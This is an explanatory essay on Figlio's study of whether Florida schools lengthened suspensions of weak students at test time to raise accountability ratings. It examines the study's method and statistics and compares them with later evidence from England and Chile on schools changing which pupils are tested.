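# Figlio's "Testing, Crime and Punishment": did Florida schools use suspensions to raise their test results?

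## Why might a school suspend a weak student for longer at test time, and how could anyone tell?

In *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2005), David Figlio, an economist at the University of Florida, compared pairs of Florida students suspended for the same incident. The student with weaker test scores tended to get the longer suspension, and this gap grew around the dates of the state test, but only in the grades whose scores counted for the school.

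The test was the Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test (FCAT), which the state first gave in 1997. Florida soon used it to grade schools publicly, with money for the best and sanctions for the worst, a kind of policy usually called school accountability. Figlio attributes the pattern to schools preferring to have their weakest students at home on test day. A weak student who is absent has no score, so the school's result goes up without anyone learning more.

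Campbell's law predicts this kind of behavior. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how to evaluate public programs, argued in the 1970s that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it is meant to track. He thought this applied to schools. Achievement tests may well be good indicators of what students know when teachers teach normally, for general competence, he argued, but once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and distort the teaching too.

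Goodhart's law comes from British monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern will usually break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). Most people know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, a blog essay from Unintended Consequences, traces her version to a paper on audits of British universities. Goodhart's law concerns only the measure, but Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity behind it, which in Florida included school discipline.

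Daniel Koretz, a Harvard specialist in educational testing, treats American test-based accountability as a textbook case of Campbell's law. *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*, a Brookings review of his book, lists manipulation of which students take the test among the documented effects. Suspension would be one way to do this, because it changes the testing pool, meaning the students who take the test and so count toward the school's result.

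### What Florida rewarded, 1997 to 2000

The incentive differed across the four years that Figlio studied. In February 1997 every student in grades 4, 5, 8 and 10 took FCAT questions in reading and math, but the Florida Department of Education describes this as a field test, meant to check the questions before they were used for scoring. The state gave the first real FCAT in January 1998 and published the results, but a school's official rating for 1997-98 still rested on other tests. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Analysis* (1999) of that year's education law lists these as nationally normed tests, the state writing test and the high school competency test. A school with poor FCAT results in 1998 therefore risked bad publicity but no sanction based on those results.

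Florida began giving schools letter grades with the 1998-99 results. As Sandham (1999) reported in *In First for States, Florida Releases Graded ‘Report Cards’ for Schools*, 185 schools got an A, 78 got an F, and nearly half of the state's 2,500 schools got a C. Schools that got an A or improved markedly could receive up to $100 per student, or up to $60,000 for a school of 600. If a school got two Fs within four years, its students would be entitled to private-school vouchers worth about $4,000 each. According to the Florida Senate's *School Grading and Opportunity Scholarships* (2000), only two elementary schools met this condition in 1999, about 58 of their students used vouchers to move to private schools, and no further school qualified in 2000.

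Figlio counts 1998-99 as a year of the stronger regime, but the governor signed the law on June 21, 1999, months after that year's test. Principals who decided on suspensions in early 1999 were working under an older rule, adopted by the State Board of Education in November 1998, which already brought FCAT scores into the school's rating. Figlio's choice is reasonable if schools expected the law, but 1999-2000 was the first year in which students took the test with letter grades and vouchers already in law.

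State rules did not tie a teacher's salary or a principal's job to FCAT scores in this period. The 1999 law gave districts until June 30, 2002 to base at least 5 percent of salaries on annual performance. Staff could still gain, because the Florida Statutes' *Florida School Recognition Program* (2000) let a school spend its award on one-off bonuses for faculty and staff. In a University of Florida press release, *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows* (2006), Figlio also said that principals get promoted or demoted because of the ratings, and that families use them to decide where to live.

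### What an absent student was worth

The FCAT sorted students into five levels, with level 1 the lowest. In reading and math, the lower letter grades depended on the share of tested students at level 2 or above. The Florida Department of Education's *1998-1999 School Accountability Report Guide* (1999) set the minimum at 60 percent in both subjects, with a separate minimum for writing. A school that missed the minimum in one or two of the three subjects got a D, and a school that missed it in all three got an F.

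Suppose a school has 100 eligible students, of whom 65 would reach level 2. If everyone takes the test, the pass rate is 65 percent. If two of the 35 who would fail are absent, it rises to 65/98, or 66.3 percent. In general, when *P* of *N* students would pass and *k* students who would fail are absent, the rate rises from *P/N* to *P/(N − k)*. If instead one student who would have passed is absent, the rate falls to 64/99, or 64.6 percent. The school therefore has a reason to keep weak students away and to get strong ones in.

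Participation rules limited how much a school could raise its results this way. A school had to test 95 percent of its students to earn an A, which caps the invented school's rate at 65/95, or 68.4 percent. A B required 90 percent, which puts the cap at 65/90, or 72.2 percent. In 1998-99 a school that tested fewer than 90 percent could still get a C, and the state withheld the grade only at 80 percent or less. A year later, the Florida Department of Education's *1999-2000 School Accountability Report Guide Sheet* extended the 90 percent requirement to grades C and D. An early draft of the study, Figlio's *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2003), describes a 95 percent threshold for all schools in both of Florida's rating systems, but under the state's guides most schools could leave more students untested than that.

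A gain of one percentage point matters much more to a school just below a grade cutoff than to one in the middle of a grade band. With 59 of 100 students at level 2, the invented school misses the minimum. If two weak students are absent, the share rises to 59/98, or 60.2 percent, and the school passes. Some real schools were also near the cutoff. Education Week (2001) described a school that received an F in 1998-99 with 56 percent of its fourth graders at level 2 or above in reading and 57 percent of its fifth graders in math. It had tested 98 percent of its students, so it had evidently not kept many away from the test. If about 7 percent more of its fourth graders had missed the reading test, all of them students at level 1, the school would have met the reading minimum and received a D.

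A school that wanted to keep a weak student from taking the FCAT had reason to prefer a long suspension. Schools held a limited number of make-up sessions within the assigned period, so a student suspended for one day could often still take the test, while a suspension of a week or more might cover the make-up dates as well. Longer suspensions also did not directly hurt a school's grade. To earn an A in 1999, a school needed a below-average share of students suspended, but this criterion counted students rather than days, so lengthening a suspension did not change the figure.

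There were also limits on what a school could gain by suspending weak students at test time. The state investigated schools where large numbers of students missed the test, and some weak students' scores didn't count anyway. According to the Florida Senate, about 80 percent of fourth-grade test records counted toward school grades in 2000. Most students in special education were among those excluded, and keeping an excluded student at home did not improve the school's result.

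### Why a plain comparison of suspensions fails

In Figlio's data, suspensions averaged 2.35 days for low-scoring students and 1.91 days for higher-scoring students. Press coverage, including *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (Greifner, 2006), featured these figures prominently. But they are averages over the whole school year, and by themselves they are no evidence that testing had anything to do with the difference. Weak students may commit worse offenses, have longer disciplinary records, or attend schools that punish everybody more harshly. A comparison limited to the weeks around the test would have the same problems and one more, because weak students might behave worse when a test is near.

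Figlio compared students who were suspended for the same incident. School district records for 1996-97 to 1999-2000 gave the date and length of each suspension and showed which students were suspended together, and Figlio matched those students to their earlier test scores. The analysis uses only incidents in which exactly two students were suspended and both had known prior scores. There were 41,803 of these, in 504 schools. In nearly 60 percent of them, the two students received suspensions of different lengths, and the method depends on these differences.

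### Three contrasts

Comparing the low achiever with the higher achiever in the same incident controls for the seriousness of the incident, the school and the principal, but not for each student's share of the blame. One student may have started the fight, and if low achievers start more fights than higher achievers, they will get longer suspensions even in a school that punishes fairly.

Figlio asked whether the low achiever's extra punishment changed during the testing window, the period assigned to the FCAT and its make-up sessions, which fell in January, March or both, depending on the year. Subtracting the punishment gap outside the window from the gap inside it removes the effect of any steady difference in blame or steady prejudice against weak students. It doesn't remove the effect of anything that changes with the season. For example, weak students under exam stress might really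 become the worse offenders in those weeks.

Comparing grades helps to test this last possibility. FCAT scores counted for the school only in grades 4, 5, 8 and 10, the high-stakes grades. Students in nearly all the other grades also took standardized tests during the same window, and these could affect their own course placement or promotion, so the stakes for students were roughly similar across grades. Exam stress should therefore affect suspensions in grade 7 as well as grade 8, whereas a school's wish to improve its result should affect them only in grade 8.

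Figlio estimates all of this in a single regression, an equation that splits the length of a suspension into parts. Written out, it is:

*Days = incident effect + β·First + γ·Low + δ·Stakes + λ·(Low × Window) + μ·(Low × Stakes) + ν·(Window × Stakes) + τ·(Low × Window × Stakes) + month terms + error*

Each named variable is 1 or 0. *First* marks a student's first suspension, *Low* marks a low achiever, *Stakes* marks a student in a high-stakes grade, and *Window* marks an incident in the testing window. The month terms allow the extra punishment for low achievers to vary by month. Figlio also ran the equation with the number of days replaced by whether the suspension lasted at least five days, and again by whether it lasted at least ten.

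The incident effect is a separate constant for each incident (economists call it a fixed effect). It accounts for everything the two students have in common, such as the school, the date and how serious the incident was. *Window* does not appear on its own because it depends on the date, which is the same for both students. The constant does not account for differences between the two students, including their share of the blame.

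To see what τ measures, take a pair with one low and one higher achiever, in the same grade and with the same disciplinary record, and subtract the second student's days from the first's. The incident effect disappears. Leaving the month terms aside, the low achiever's extra days are then as follows, with invented numbers to show the arithmetic:

| Low achiever's extra days | Rest of the year | Testing window | Change |
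|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes grades | γ + μ = 0.4 | γ + μ + λ + τ = 0.9 | λ + τ = 0.5 |
| Other grades | γ = 0.5 | γ + λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.1 |

Subtracting the lower change from the upper one gives the triple difference, τ, which here is 0.4 days. The study's case depends on whether τ is above zero. Weak students being more to blame for their offenses cannot alone make it positive. Their blame would also have to increase during the test weeks, and increase more in grades 4, 5, 8 and 10 than in other grades. Figlio's main estimates use the three years starting in 1997-98, when the state reported scores. He uses 1996-97 as a separate check because that year's test was a field test, which schools had no reason to manipulate.

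### Who counted as a low achiever

Figlio could not sort students by their FCAT results, because students who missed the test had none. Instead, he used each student's combined reading and math score from the previous year on a national test (the Iowa Test of Basic Skills or a Stanford test, depending on the district), divided by the average for that grade and year. He then estimated how well those scores predicted FCAT results and set a cutoff at the score where a student had a 35 percent chance of scoring in level 1. He classified students below that cutoff as low achievers.

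The dividing line follows the state's own rules, which at the bottom of the scale depended on whether a student scored at level 1 or reached level 2. The low-achiever label is still somewhat broad, because a student right at the cutoff was more likely to pass than to fail. A principal who knew the students would have drawn up a shorter and more accurate list. Figlio moved the cutoff between 25 and 50 percent and reports that the basic results stayed the same. At the 35 percent cutoff, 42 percent of suspended students count as low achievers, almost one and a half times the rate among students in general. Another 14 percent of suspended students had no prior score, and the main analysis leaves out their incidents.

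### What the records leave out

The data identify the incident and the length of each suspension, but not the offense, so a shoving match cannot be distinguished from a serious assault. They also do not record who was to blame, and Figlio concedes in the 2003 draft that nobody can tell from them whether one student deserved the harsher penalty. The incident effect solves the first problem, since both students were involved in the same incident. Blame is harder to account for, and for that Figlio relies on the comparisons between times of year and between grades.

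The districts are also anonymous. The 2003 draft, which used the same number of incidents, describes them as two populous counties that supplied their records on condition of confidentiality. The evidence may therefore come from two large school systems rather than all of Florida, and an outside researcher trying to repeat the analysis would not know which districts to ask for records.

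## What did Figlio find, and how firm is it?

Figlio's main estimate of the triple difference is 0.604 days, with a standard error of 0.277. In high-stakes grades, the low achiever's extra punishment grew by about 0.6 days more during the testing window than in other grades. A standard error measures how far chance would typically push an estimate from the true value. This estimate is about 2.2 times its standard error, slightly above the ratio of about 2 conventionally required for statistical significance at the 5 percent level. But the range of values compatible with the data (the 95 percent confidence interval) is wide, from about 0.06 to 1.15 days.

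Suspensions in two-student incidents averaged 2.06 days, so 0.6 days is almost 30 percent of a typical suspension. It is also larger than the reduction for first-time offenders, who received about a third of a day less than repeat offenders.

The results for long suspensions are large but less certain. The triple difference is 7.1 percentage points (standard error 3.7) for suspensions of five days or more, and 4.1 points (2.5) for ten days or more. Overall, 20 percent of suspensions in two-student incidents lasted at least five days and 8 percent lasted at least ten. Figlio calls all three estimates significant "at conventional levels", but the five-day result falls just short of significance at the 5 percent level and the ten-day result is borderline at the 10 percent level.

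Long suspensions probably account for most of the average effect. If 4.1 of every 100 low achievers went from two days to ten, and another 3 went from two days to five, that would add about 0.4 days to the average. This fits the incentive to keep low achievers from being tested, since students given short suspensions could often still attend a make-up session.

The regression coefficients also give the low achiever's extra days in each period:

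| Low achiever's extra days | Rest of the year | Testing window | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes grades | 0.278 | 0.932 | 0.654 |
| Other grades | 0.469 | 0.519 | 0.050 |

The estimates in the first two columns are imprecise, and they apply to a single baseline month because the regression lets the gap vary from month to month. The 0.604 days is the difference between the two changes.

Schools seem to have become more lenient with higher achievers and harsher with low achievers. During the window, punishments in high-stakes grades fell by 0.239 days for higher achievers and rose by 0.365 days (0.604 minus 0.239) for low achievers, relative to other grades. Figlio expected some leniency, since the state investigated schools where many students missed the test. These two estimates are less certain than the 0.604-day gap between them, because the 0.239 comes entirely from incidents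 that involved one student in a high-stakes grade and one in another grade. When both students are in the same grade, the incident effect absorbs any general change in punishment.

The margins of error are wide for a study of 41,803 incidents because few of those incidents can be used to measure what schools did around test time. The Florida Department of Education (2002) scheduled two weeks for tests and make-ups in 2003. Figlio also includes the week before testing, so if the schedules in the study years were similar, his test window covered about three of the 36 weeks in a school year. Suppose also that incidents occurred evenly over the year, that about 40 percent involved high-stakes grades, and that low and higher achievers got into trouble together at random. Then in only about 500 incidents in the main analysis would a school have suspended a low and a higher achiever from a high-stakes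 grade during the window. This rough calculation is not from the paper, but it helps explain why the confidence interval almost reaches zero.

Figlio found similar results across schools at different performance levels. The response was strongest in the most affluent tenth of schools, but the difference from other schools was not statistically significant. The similarity is somewhat surprising if schools acted mainly out of fear of being graded F. Figlio suggests that strong schools also compete for reputation and may find it easier to identify the few students likely to fail.

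### Two common misreadings

The testing effect was on how long suspensions lasted, and there is no sign that schools suspended low achievers relatively more often during testing. In high-stakes grades, low achievers were 2.60 times as likely as higher achievers to be suspended during the testing window, and 2.57 times as likely during the rest of the year. In other grades the ratios were 2.60 and 2.61. The University of Florida press release described weaker students as "more likely to be suspended at test time", and Greifner reported the study in similar terms. This is literally true, but only because weaker students were more likely to be suspended all year.

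The year-round averages of 2.35 and 1.91 days are also easy to misread. Both accounts print them next to the claim about test time, so a reader could mistake the gap between them for the effect of testing. An earlier Education Week report, Olson's *Selective Discipline Raising Scores?* (2005), correctly presents them as averages across the school year.

### Other explanations

Weak students might misbehave on purpose to get out of the test. Figlio raised this possibility in a reminder left in his 2003 draft ("Might be test avoidance?"), and he answers it in the 2005 paper with the ratios above. If low achievers were trying to get suspended, their share of suspensions should rise near the test, and it doesn't. The answer is good but not quite direct, because the records count suspensions, not misbehavior. Schools could in theory have overlooked just enough extra offenses to keep the ratio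 steady, though that would be quite a coincidence.

A harder objection is that low achievers might have been more to blame for the incidents in those weeks, even if they were not in trouble more often. Figlio replies only indirectly, by pointing out that incidents with only one suspended student follow the same steady pattern over the year, and he concedes that he cannot tell whether incidents were more serious during testing. The comparison with other grades, where students faced similar stakes, answers the objection better.

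Tenth grade is a partial exception. According to the Florida Department of Education's *History of Florida's Statewide Assessment Program*, a high enough FCAT score in tenth grade could exempt a student from the state's high school competency test, under standards set in fall 1998. Stronger tenth graders therefore had their own reason to stay out of trouble and be present. But 63 percent of the students in Figlio's incidents were in middle school, where this exemption did not apply.

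Parents of stronger students might also have persuaded principals to shorten suspensions so that their children could take the test. Figlio found no evidence that, among students with suspensions of equal length, higher achievers took the test more often. This is some evidence that their families were not especially keen on testing, but it is a weak check for lobbying, because successful lobbying would have shortened suspensions and the comparison holds length constant. The increase in low achievers' punishments is a better argument against this explanation, since parents who won shorter suspensions for their own children would not have lengthened anyone else's. But that increase depends on the shaky split between the two groups.

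Figlio tested whether race, poverty or sex, rather than low scores, explained the result. Black students, poorer students and boys all received longer suspensions on average, so schools might have become harsher toward one of these groups at test time. He added each characteristic to the regression, along with its interactions with the testing window and the type of grade (high-stakes or not). The estimate for low achievers changed only from 0.604 to 0.618 days (standard error 0.279), and none of the other characteristics had a significant effect of its own in the test weeks of high-stakes grades. Traits missing from the records, such as a reputation for disrupting class, could still explain the result.

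### The year before scores counted

For 1996-97, the field-test year, Figlio's estimate is -0.011 days with a standard error of 0.569, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about -1.1 to 1.1 days. The 0.604 days estimated for the later years is well within that interval, so the estimate is too imprecise to establish that schools behaved differently before scores counted.

The paper also describes the change between 1996-97 and the later years as significant at the 10 percent level. The change is 0.615 days, and the corresponding changes for suspensions of at least five and ten days are 13.3 and 12.2 percentage points. These claims are hard to reconcile with the paper's standard errors. If the estimates for the two periods are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of 0.277² + 0.569², or 0.633 days. The t-value is then 0.615/0.633, or 0.97, but significance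 at the 10 percent level requires about 1.65. The same calculation gives t-values of 1.3 for suspensions of at least five days and 1.4 for those of at least ten.

Figlio does not report this calculation, and the estimates may not be fully independent, since the same schools appear in both periods. But the change in days would be significant at the 10 percent level only if the two estimates had a correlation above 0.8, which seems unlikely for different school years. He also says the results are about 25 percent larger, and more significant, when he compares 1996-97 only with 1998-99 and 1999-2000, but he gives no standard errors for that comparison.

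Figlio's test dates also don't all match the state's. He places every testing window in January, March or both, but the Florida Department of Education dates the tests to February 1997, January 1998, February 1999, and February and March 2000. He may just have described the dates loosely. But if he used the wrong weeks in his analysis for some years, he treated ordinary weeks as test weeks, which would usually make a real effect look smaller. It would also make the 1996-97 check even less informative.

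Without a convincing before-and-after comparison, the case that accountability was the cause depends mostly on differences between high-stakes and other grades in the later years. Those differences are still fairly good evidence, because the grades shared schools, principals and a calendar.

### What changed between drafts

Figlio's 2003 draft uses each student's prior score directly instead of dividing students into two groups, with separate regressions for high-stakes and other grades. In high-stakes grades, a student whose score was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread of scores) lower received an extra 0.19 days of suspension outside the testing window and 0.34 days inside it. The difference between those two figures has a p-value of 0.06, meaning that chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6 percent of the time if there were no real one. In other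 grades, the extra suspension was 0.23 days outside the window and 0.20 days inside it. The main pattern therefore does not depend on how Figlio defined a low achiever.

The draft also reported a result that Figlio later dropped. He had reasoned that in the "cram period", the two weeks of drilling before the test, schools would most want to keep students near the passing mark in class. They would have less reason to keep the weakest students, who would probably fail anyway, or the strongest, who would pass anyway. In the draft, students at around the 40th percentile, close to the passing mark, received the lightest punishments, but only in high-stakes grades. The evidence was weak, with a p-value of 0.07 for the curve in the relationship between test scores and punishment.

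The 2005 paper does not mention the cram period and counts the last week before the test as part of the testing window. That choice matters because the two theories make different predictions for that week. Nothing suggests that Figlio moved the boundary to get a better result, but a researcher who sets the boundary after seeing the data has some room to choose one that gives a significant estimate. The paper does not report results without that week.

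The versions also differ on a background result. First suspensions were no shorter than later ones in the draft, but clearly shorter in the 2005 working paper. The draft counted first suspensions within each school year, so a change in definition may explain the difference. The abstract of Figlio's 2006 journal article gives the same number of incidents and the same conclusions as the 2005 working paper.

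### Did longer suspensions keep students from the test?

Figlio found that students suspended for a week or more during the window were twice as likely to miss the reading and math tests as students without such a suspension. Students suspended for two weeks or more were about two and a half times as likely to miss them.

He then compared the two students in each incident during the window. The low achiever was 12.3 percentage points more likely than the other student to miss the FCAT. For incidents at other times of year, the difference was 0.1 points. This is what the theory predicts, but the sample was small and the 12.3-point difference is significant only at the 14 percent level. That implies a standard error of about 8 points, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative.

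The estimate also looks too large. By the regression's estimate, the share of students suspended for at least five days in high-stakes grades during the window was about 11 points higher among low achievers than among higher achievers. If 10 percent of students would miss the test anyway and a long suspension doubled that risk, 11 extra long suspensions per 100 students would produce about one extra missed test rather than the estimated twelve. Low achievers may also have missed the test for other reasons, or chance may have inflated the estimate.

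The records also combine suspensions served at home with those served in a supervised room at school, where a student could presumably still take the test. In-school suspensions were common. Hillsborough County, the school district around Tampa, had 38,841 of them in 1999-2000, compared with 26,440 out-of-school suspensions, according to the Florida Department of Education's *Statewide Report on School Safety and Discipline Data* (2001). It is not public whether Hillsborough was one of Figlio's districts. An analysis limited to out-of-school suspensions would have tested the theory more directly.

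### The link to school results

Figlio also asked whether schools did better in years when they punished low achievers more heavily at test time. For each school and year, he divided the average suspension of low achievers by that of higher achievers. He calculated this ratio separately for the testing window and the rest of the year, then subtracted the second from the first. He then compared each school with itself across years.

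When this measure of manipulation was one standard deviation higher, the share of students at level 2 or above was 1.2 percentage points higher in reading (standard error 0.6) and 1.7 percentage points higher in math (0.9). Average scores were 2.3 points higher in reading and 3.8 in math, which is small given a standard deviation of over 40 points. The gains in the share at level 2 or above could still matter to a school near a cutoff.

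Absences alone could hardly produce gains of this size. In Figlio's districts, 10.7 percent of students were suspended in a given year, and 42 percent of those students were low achievers, so about 4.5 percent of all students were low achievers who were suspended. If each was suspended once, and a twelfth of these suspensions fell in the three-week window, then about 0.4 percent of all students were low achievers suspended during the window. Even if all of them missed the test and would have failed it, the pass rate would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point, given that two-thirds of students scored at level 2 or above.

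This bound is rough, because many students were suspended more than once. The Florida Department of Education's figures for Hillsborough show that students with any in-school suspensions had about two on average, and so did students with any out-of-school suspensions. If we assume that each suspended student had four suspensions, and that the suspensions in the window all fell on different students, the maximum gain rises to about one point. Hillsborough's middle schools issued around 845 suspensions per 1,000 students in 1999-2000, and the same reasoning gives a maximum of about two points for them.

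Absences could account for the whole association in middle schools, but only if most low achievers suspended near the test missed it because of the suspension. If the suspension raised their chance of missing it by 12.3 percentage points, which is probably too high, the gain falls to about a quarter of a point even in middle schools. Figlio calls his estimates likely upper bounds because a school that manipulates suspensions may also be trying to raise its scores in other ways. The rough calculation suggests that these other efforts, or chance, explain most of the association.

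### Intent and size

The study measures what schools did, not why they did it. Figlio told Greifner, "I don’t know the degree to which it was deliberate", but he was confident that the pattern was related to accountability. He used stronger language in the University of Florida release, where he spoke of schools trying to "game the system".

Principals may have had a motive other than removing low scores. Figlio notes that a school might want to keep out students it expects to disrupt the test. That concern could also be strongest in the weeks and grades where scores counted, so the triple difference cannot separate the two motives. Staff under pressure may also have become less patient with weak students, without any plan to raise results. In each case the rating system would have changed how schools punished students, but only a deliberate attempt to remove low scores would be gaming in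 the full sense.

Jay Greene, an education professor at the University of Arkansas who had studied the FCAT and Florida's accountability system, told Greifner that the study was valid but that the effects were relatively minimal. That is a fair description of the effect suspensions could have had on most schools' ratings, but less so of the effect on students. An extra 0.6 days is a large addition to a two-day suspension, and a few students probably lost a week or more of school.

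## Has this happened elsewhere, and what else did accountability do?

Nobody appears to have repeated Figlio's test of suspension lengths. The economics index RePEc lists dozens of works that cite his paper, and none of their titles mentions a replication. Later researchers have mostly studied other ways schools change which students are tested, or whether accountability helped students in the long run.

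The closest later check is *The dynamic nature of student discipline and discipline disparities* (Darling-Hammond, Ruiz and colleagues, 2023), which followed 46,964 students in 61 middle schools in a large American school district from 2015-16 to 2018-19. Teachers recorded each incident as it happened, so the researchers could calculate the share of students who got into trouble each day. That share rose during the autumn, fell before holidays and rose again after them, but it did not change around high-stakes tests. The researchers suggest that schools may now rely less on suspending weak students before tests, or that the practice continues but is too rare to affect the daily rate. The district may also just be unusual.

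This result is compatible with Figlio's, which was about how long suspensions lasted, not how often schools gave them. Darling-Hammond and colleagues used a daily rate for all students, which does not measure length, and they did not separate students by earlier test scores. The district recorded the exact punishment for each incident, so someone with access to its records might be able to run a closer test.

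### Other ways to change the testing pool

English schools can also use discipline to change whose results are included. A secondary school's published exam results cover the final-year pupils on its roll at a count in January, so a pupil expelled in the autumn is left out. Machin and Sandi (2018), in *Autonomous Schools and Strategic Pupil Exclusion*, found that almost 80 percent of final-year expulsions between 2001-02 and 2014-15 came before the January count, compared with well below half in each younger year group. The timing looks suspicious, but by a rough calculation from their figures, schools expelled only about one final-year pupil in a thousand before the count.

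Machin and Sandi mainly asked whether academies, which are state-funded schools with more freedom than ordinary ones, owed their better results to expulsions. Academies did expel more final-year pupils, especially those that opened before 2010. But the pupils they expelled were no weaker than the ones other schools expelled, and the academies with the largest increases in expulsions were not the ones whose results improved most. Machin and Sandi concluded that the early academies were enforcing strict discipline, not manipulating their results, and the published version, Sandi and Machin (2019), keeps that conclusion. It doesn't explain why schools in general expelled so many final-year pupils before January. One possible explanation that doesn't involve manipulation is that schools see little point in expelling a pupil who has only a few months left.

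Schools can also remove a weak student's score without suspending the student. If a rating leaves out students with disabilities, as Florida's largely did, a school gains by reclassifying a weak student as disabled. *Beyond Exclusion* (Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet, 2026) cites three studies of such reclassification: one by Julie Cullen and Randall Reback, one by Figlio and Lawrence Getzler, and one by Brian Jacob on Chicago. It also cites work by Michael Coelli and Gigi Foster on Australia, where schools induced parents to withdraw their children from the national test.

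### Attendance on test day in Chile

Bennett and colleagues' study covers Chile, which has tested students nationally for more than 30 years. The test, SIMCE, has serious consequences for schools. The government publishes the results, and parents can use them to choose a school under a national voucher system. Teachers' bonuses have depended on the results since 1996, and since 2012 the state has been able to close schools with poor results. Students have much less at stake than they did in Florida, because the government reports results only for whole schools.

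Chile pays schools according to attendance, so it has a record of who was present on each day. Bennett and colleagues used these records for 2011 to 2017, apart from the 2012 high-stakes tests, for which daily records were missing. They sorted students by their grade average relative to others in the same school and grade. For each group, they compared attendance on the test day with attendance five school days earlier, then subtracted the same change among similar students in grades that had no test:

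*Effect = (test day − five school days earlier, tested grade) − (test day − five school days earlier, untested grades)*

Among the weakest tenth of second graders, for example, attendance fell from 85 percent to 79 percent on the test day, while among the weakest tenth in untested grades it rose from 84 to 85 percent. The difference between these changes gives an effect of about −7 percentage points. Subtracting the effect for weak students from the effect for strong ones gives a triple difference much like Figlio's.

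The table gives the range of estimates across years, in percentage points.

| Grade | Weakest tenth | Strongest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | −8 to −6 | +2 to +3 |
| 4th | −5 to −1 | +2 to +3 |
| 6th | −1 to +2 | +2 to +4 |
| 8th | −2 to +1 | +1 to +3 |
| 10th | −2 to +1 | 0 to +2 |

On test days in Chile, weak students in the early grades stayed away, while stronger students came more often than usual. Most students came slightly more often, so overall attendance usually rose by about one point. Chile's education agency compares overall attendance with that of a normal day, and by that measure attendance on test days looked good.

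Bennett and colleagues are mostly right that the loss of weak students is gone by sixth grade, but small losses reappeared in the later years. In 2017, the weakest 10% of students in both eighth and tenth grade were about 2 percentage points less likely to attend on the test day, and both estimates are statistically significant.

The Chilean results give the Florida finding only limited support because of the age pattern. Most of Figlio's students were in middle school, and at that age the Chilean effect on weak students was close to zero. The results are good evidence that the weakest students can be absent when a test counts for the school, but not that schools use suspensions to keep them away.

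### A test without stakes

Weak students might stay home simply because they dislike tests. Bennett and colleagues could check this because Chile also gives a version of SIMCE that has no consequences. The education agency uses it to try out new questions and keep scores comparable over time. It picks the schools at random within about 20 groups and follows almost the same procedures as for the real test, including notifying parents, but never calculates or publishes school results.

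Attendance barely changed on these test days. The estimates for the weakest tenth range from −1 to +2 points across five combinations of grade and year, and only the +2 comes close to significance. In second grade, the estimate is −1 point with a standard error of about 1, which rules out the 6-to-8-point losses seen on the real test. The comparison is weaker for fourth grade because no fourth graders took the version without stakes. The nearest group, fifth graders in 2012, showed no effect.

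This is a much stronger control than Florida's field test of 1996-97, for which Figlio's estimate was too imprecise to rule out the effect he found later. The Chilean estimates are precise enough to distinguish no effect from a large one, at least for second graders. The schools that gave the test without stakes were also chosen at random, so they were probably similar to other schools. In Florida every school took part in the field test, so the only comparison was with later years, when other things may have changed too. The Chilean comparison has some of the same problem, since second graders took the test without stakes in 2011 and with stakes from 2013 to 2015.

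The comparison shows that the stakes mattered, but it doesn't show who decided that a child would stay home. Disability exemptions don't explain the absences, because the results were nearly the same without the exempted students. In surveys of students who took the 2017 test, the weakest tenth of fourth graders were 12 percentage points less likely than the strongest tenth to report that teachers had told them about the test, and 16 points less likely to report that the school had notified their parents. This suggests that more weak students could miss the test just because a school put less effort into reminding their families.

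The survey also asked whether teachers had promised good grades if the school did well. About half of the weakest fourth graders remembered such a promise, compared with about a fifth of the strongest. Bennett and colleagues think schools may have used these promises to encourage weak students to stay away. But the promises could just as easily have encouraged them to attend, and the survey could not include anyone who missed the test.

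### What could stop it

Florida changed its incentives in 2002. Cathy Schroeder, a spokeswoman for the state education department, told Greifner that keeping low achievers from the test would no longer help a school, because rewards now depended on improvement instead of overall performance. Whether she is right depends on how the state measures improvement. If it compares a school's pass rate with last year's, the school still gains when weak students are absent. If it tracks each student's progress, a weak student who learns a lot helps the school, so a low starting score is no longer a reason to exclude anyone. But the school would still gain from the absence of students it expects to make little progress.

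Another remedy is to require schools to test nearly everyone. Florida did this in the years Figlio studied, and at least 24 American states now attach consequences to testing fewer than 95 percent of students. This limits how many students a school can leave out, but the school can still choose which few to leave out. It also penalizes schools whose students are often absent for other reasons. Bennett and colleagues simulated a 95 percent rule for fourth grade in Chile's capital region in 2017. The rule would have penalized 98 percent of the schools they suspected of strategic behavior and 43 percent of the others. About six in ten of the penalized schools would therefore have been ones they did not suspect.

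The state could instead count missing students as low scorers. If *P* of *N* students pass, the pass rate is *P/N* no matter how many weak students stay home, so the school gains nothing from their absence. In the Chilean simulation, a penalty of this kind raised the average share of low scorers from 40 to 49 percent in the suspected schools, but only from 35 to 37 percent in the others. Such a penalty seems fairer than a fixed one for missing the threshold, though it still lowers schools' ratings for absences they could not prevent. It also doesn't stop a school from moving students into a category that the rating leaves out.

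Australia estimates the missing scores instead, and the economists José Ignacio Cuesta, Felipe González and Cristián Larroulet have proposed doing the same in Chile. To test their method, Bennett and colleagues removed 10 percent of scores at random and compared the estimates with the real scores. The estimates were right on average, but in a quarter of schools they were off by at least half a standard deviation. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the error appears to be an average over the missing students only. With a tenth of scores missing, an error of half a standard deviation would change the whole school's average by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. A bigger problem is that real absences are not random. If the students who stay home would have done worse than their grades suggest, the estimates will be too high.

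Bennett and colleagues prefer to look for schools with unusual absences and investigate those. They used attendance up to the day before the test to predict which students would normally have been present, then grouped schools by how far actual attendance differed from the prediction. Of 734 schools, 157 fell into a group where attendance among the weakest tenth of students was 17 percentage points lower than predicted. In this group, 17 percent of schools had the rating that can lead to closure, compared with 6 percent of the other schools, although the group had only slightly more low-income students.

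Chile had tried a simpler check from 2005 to 2007, when it flagged a school's results if the absent students had worse grades than those who took the test. Officials stopped after principals objected that weak students would have been absent anyway. A prediction based on normal attendance answers that objection because it already accounts for students who are often absent.

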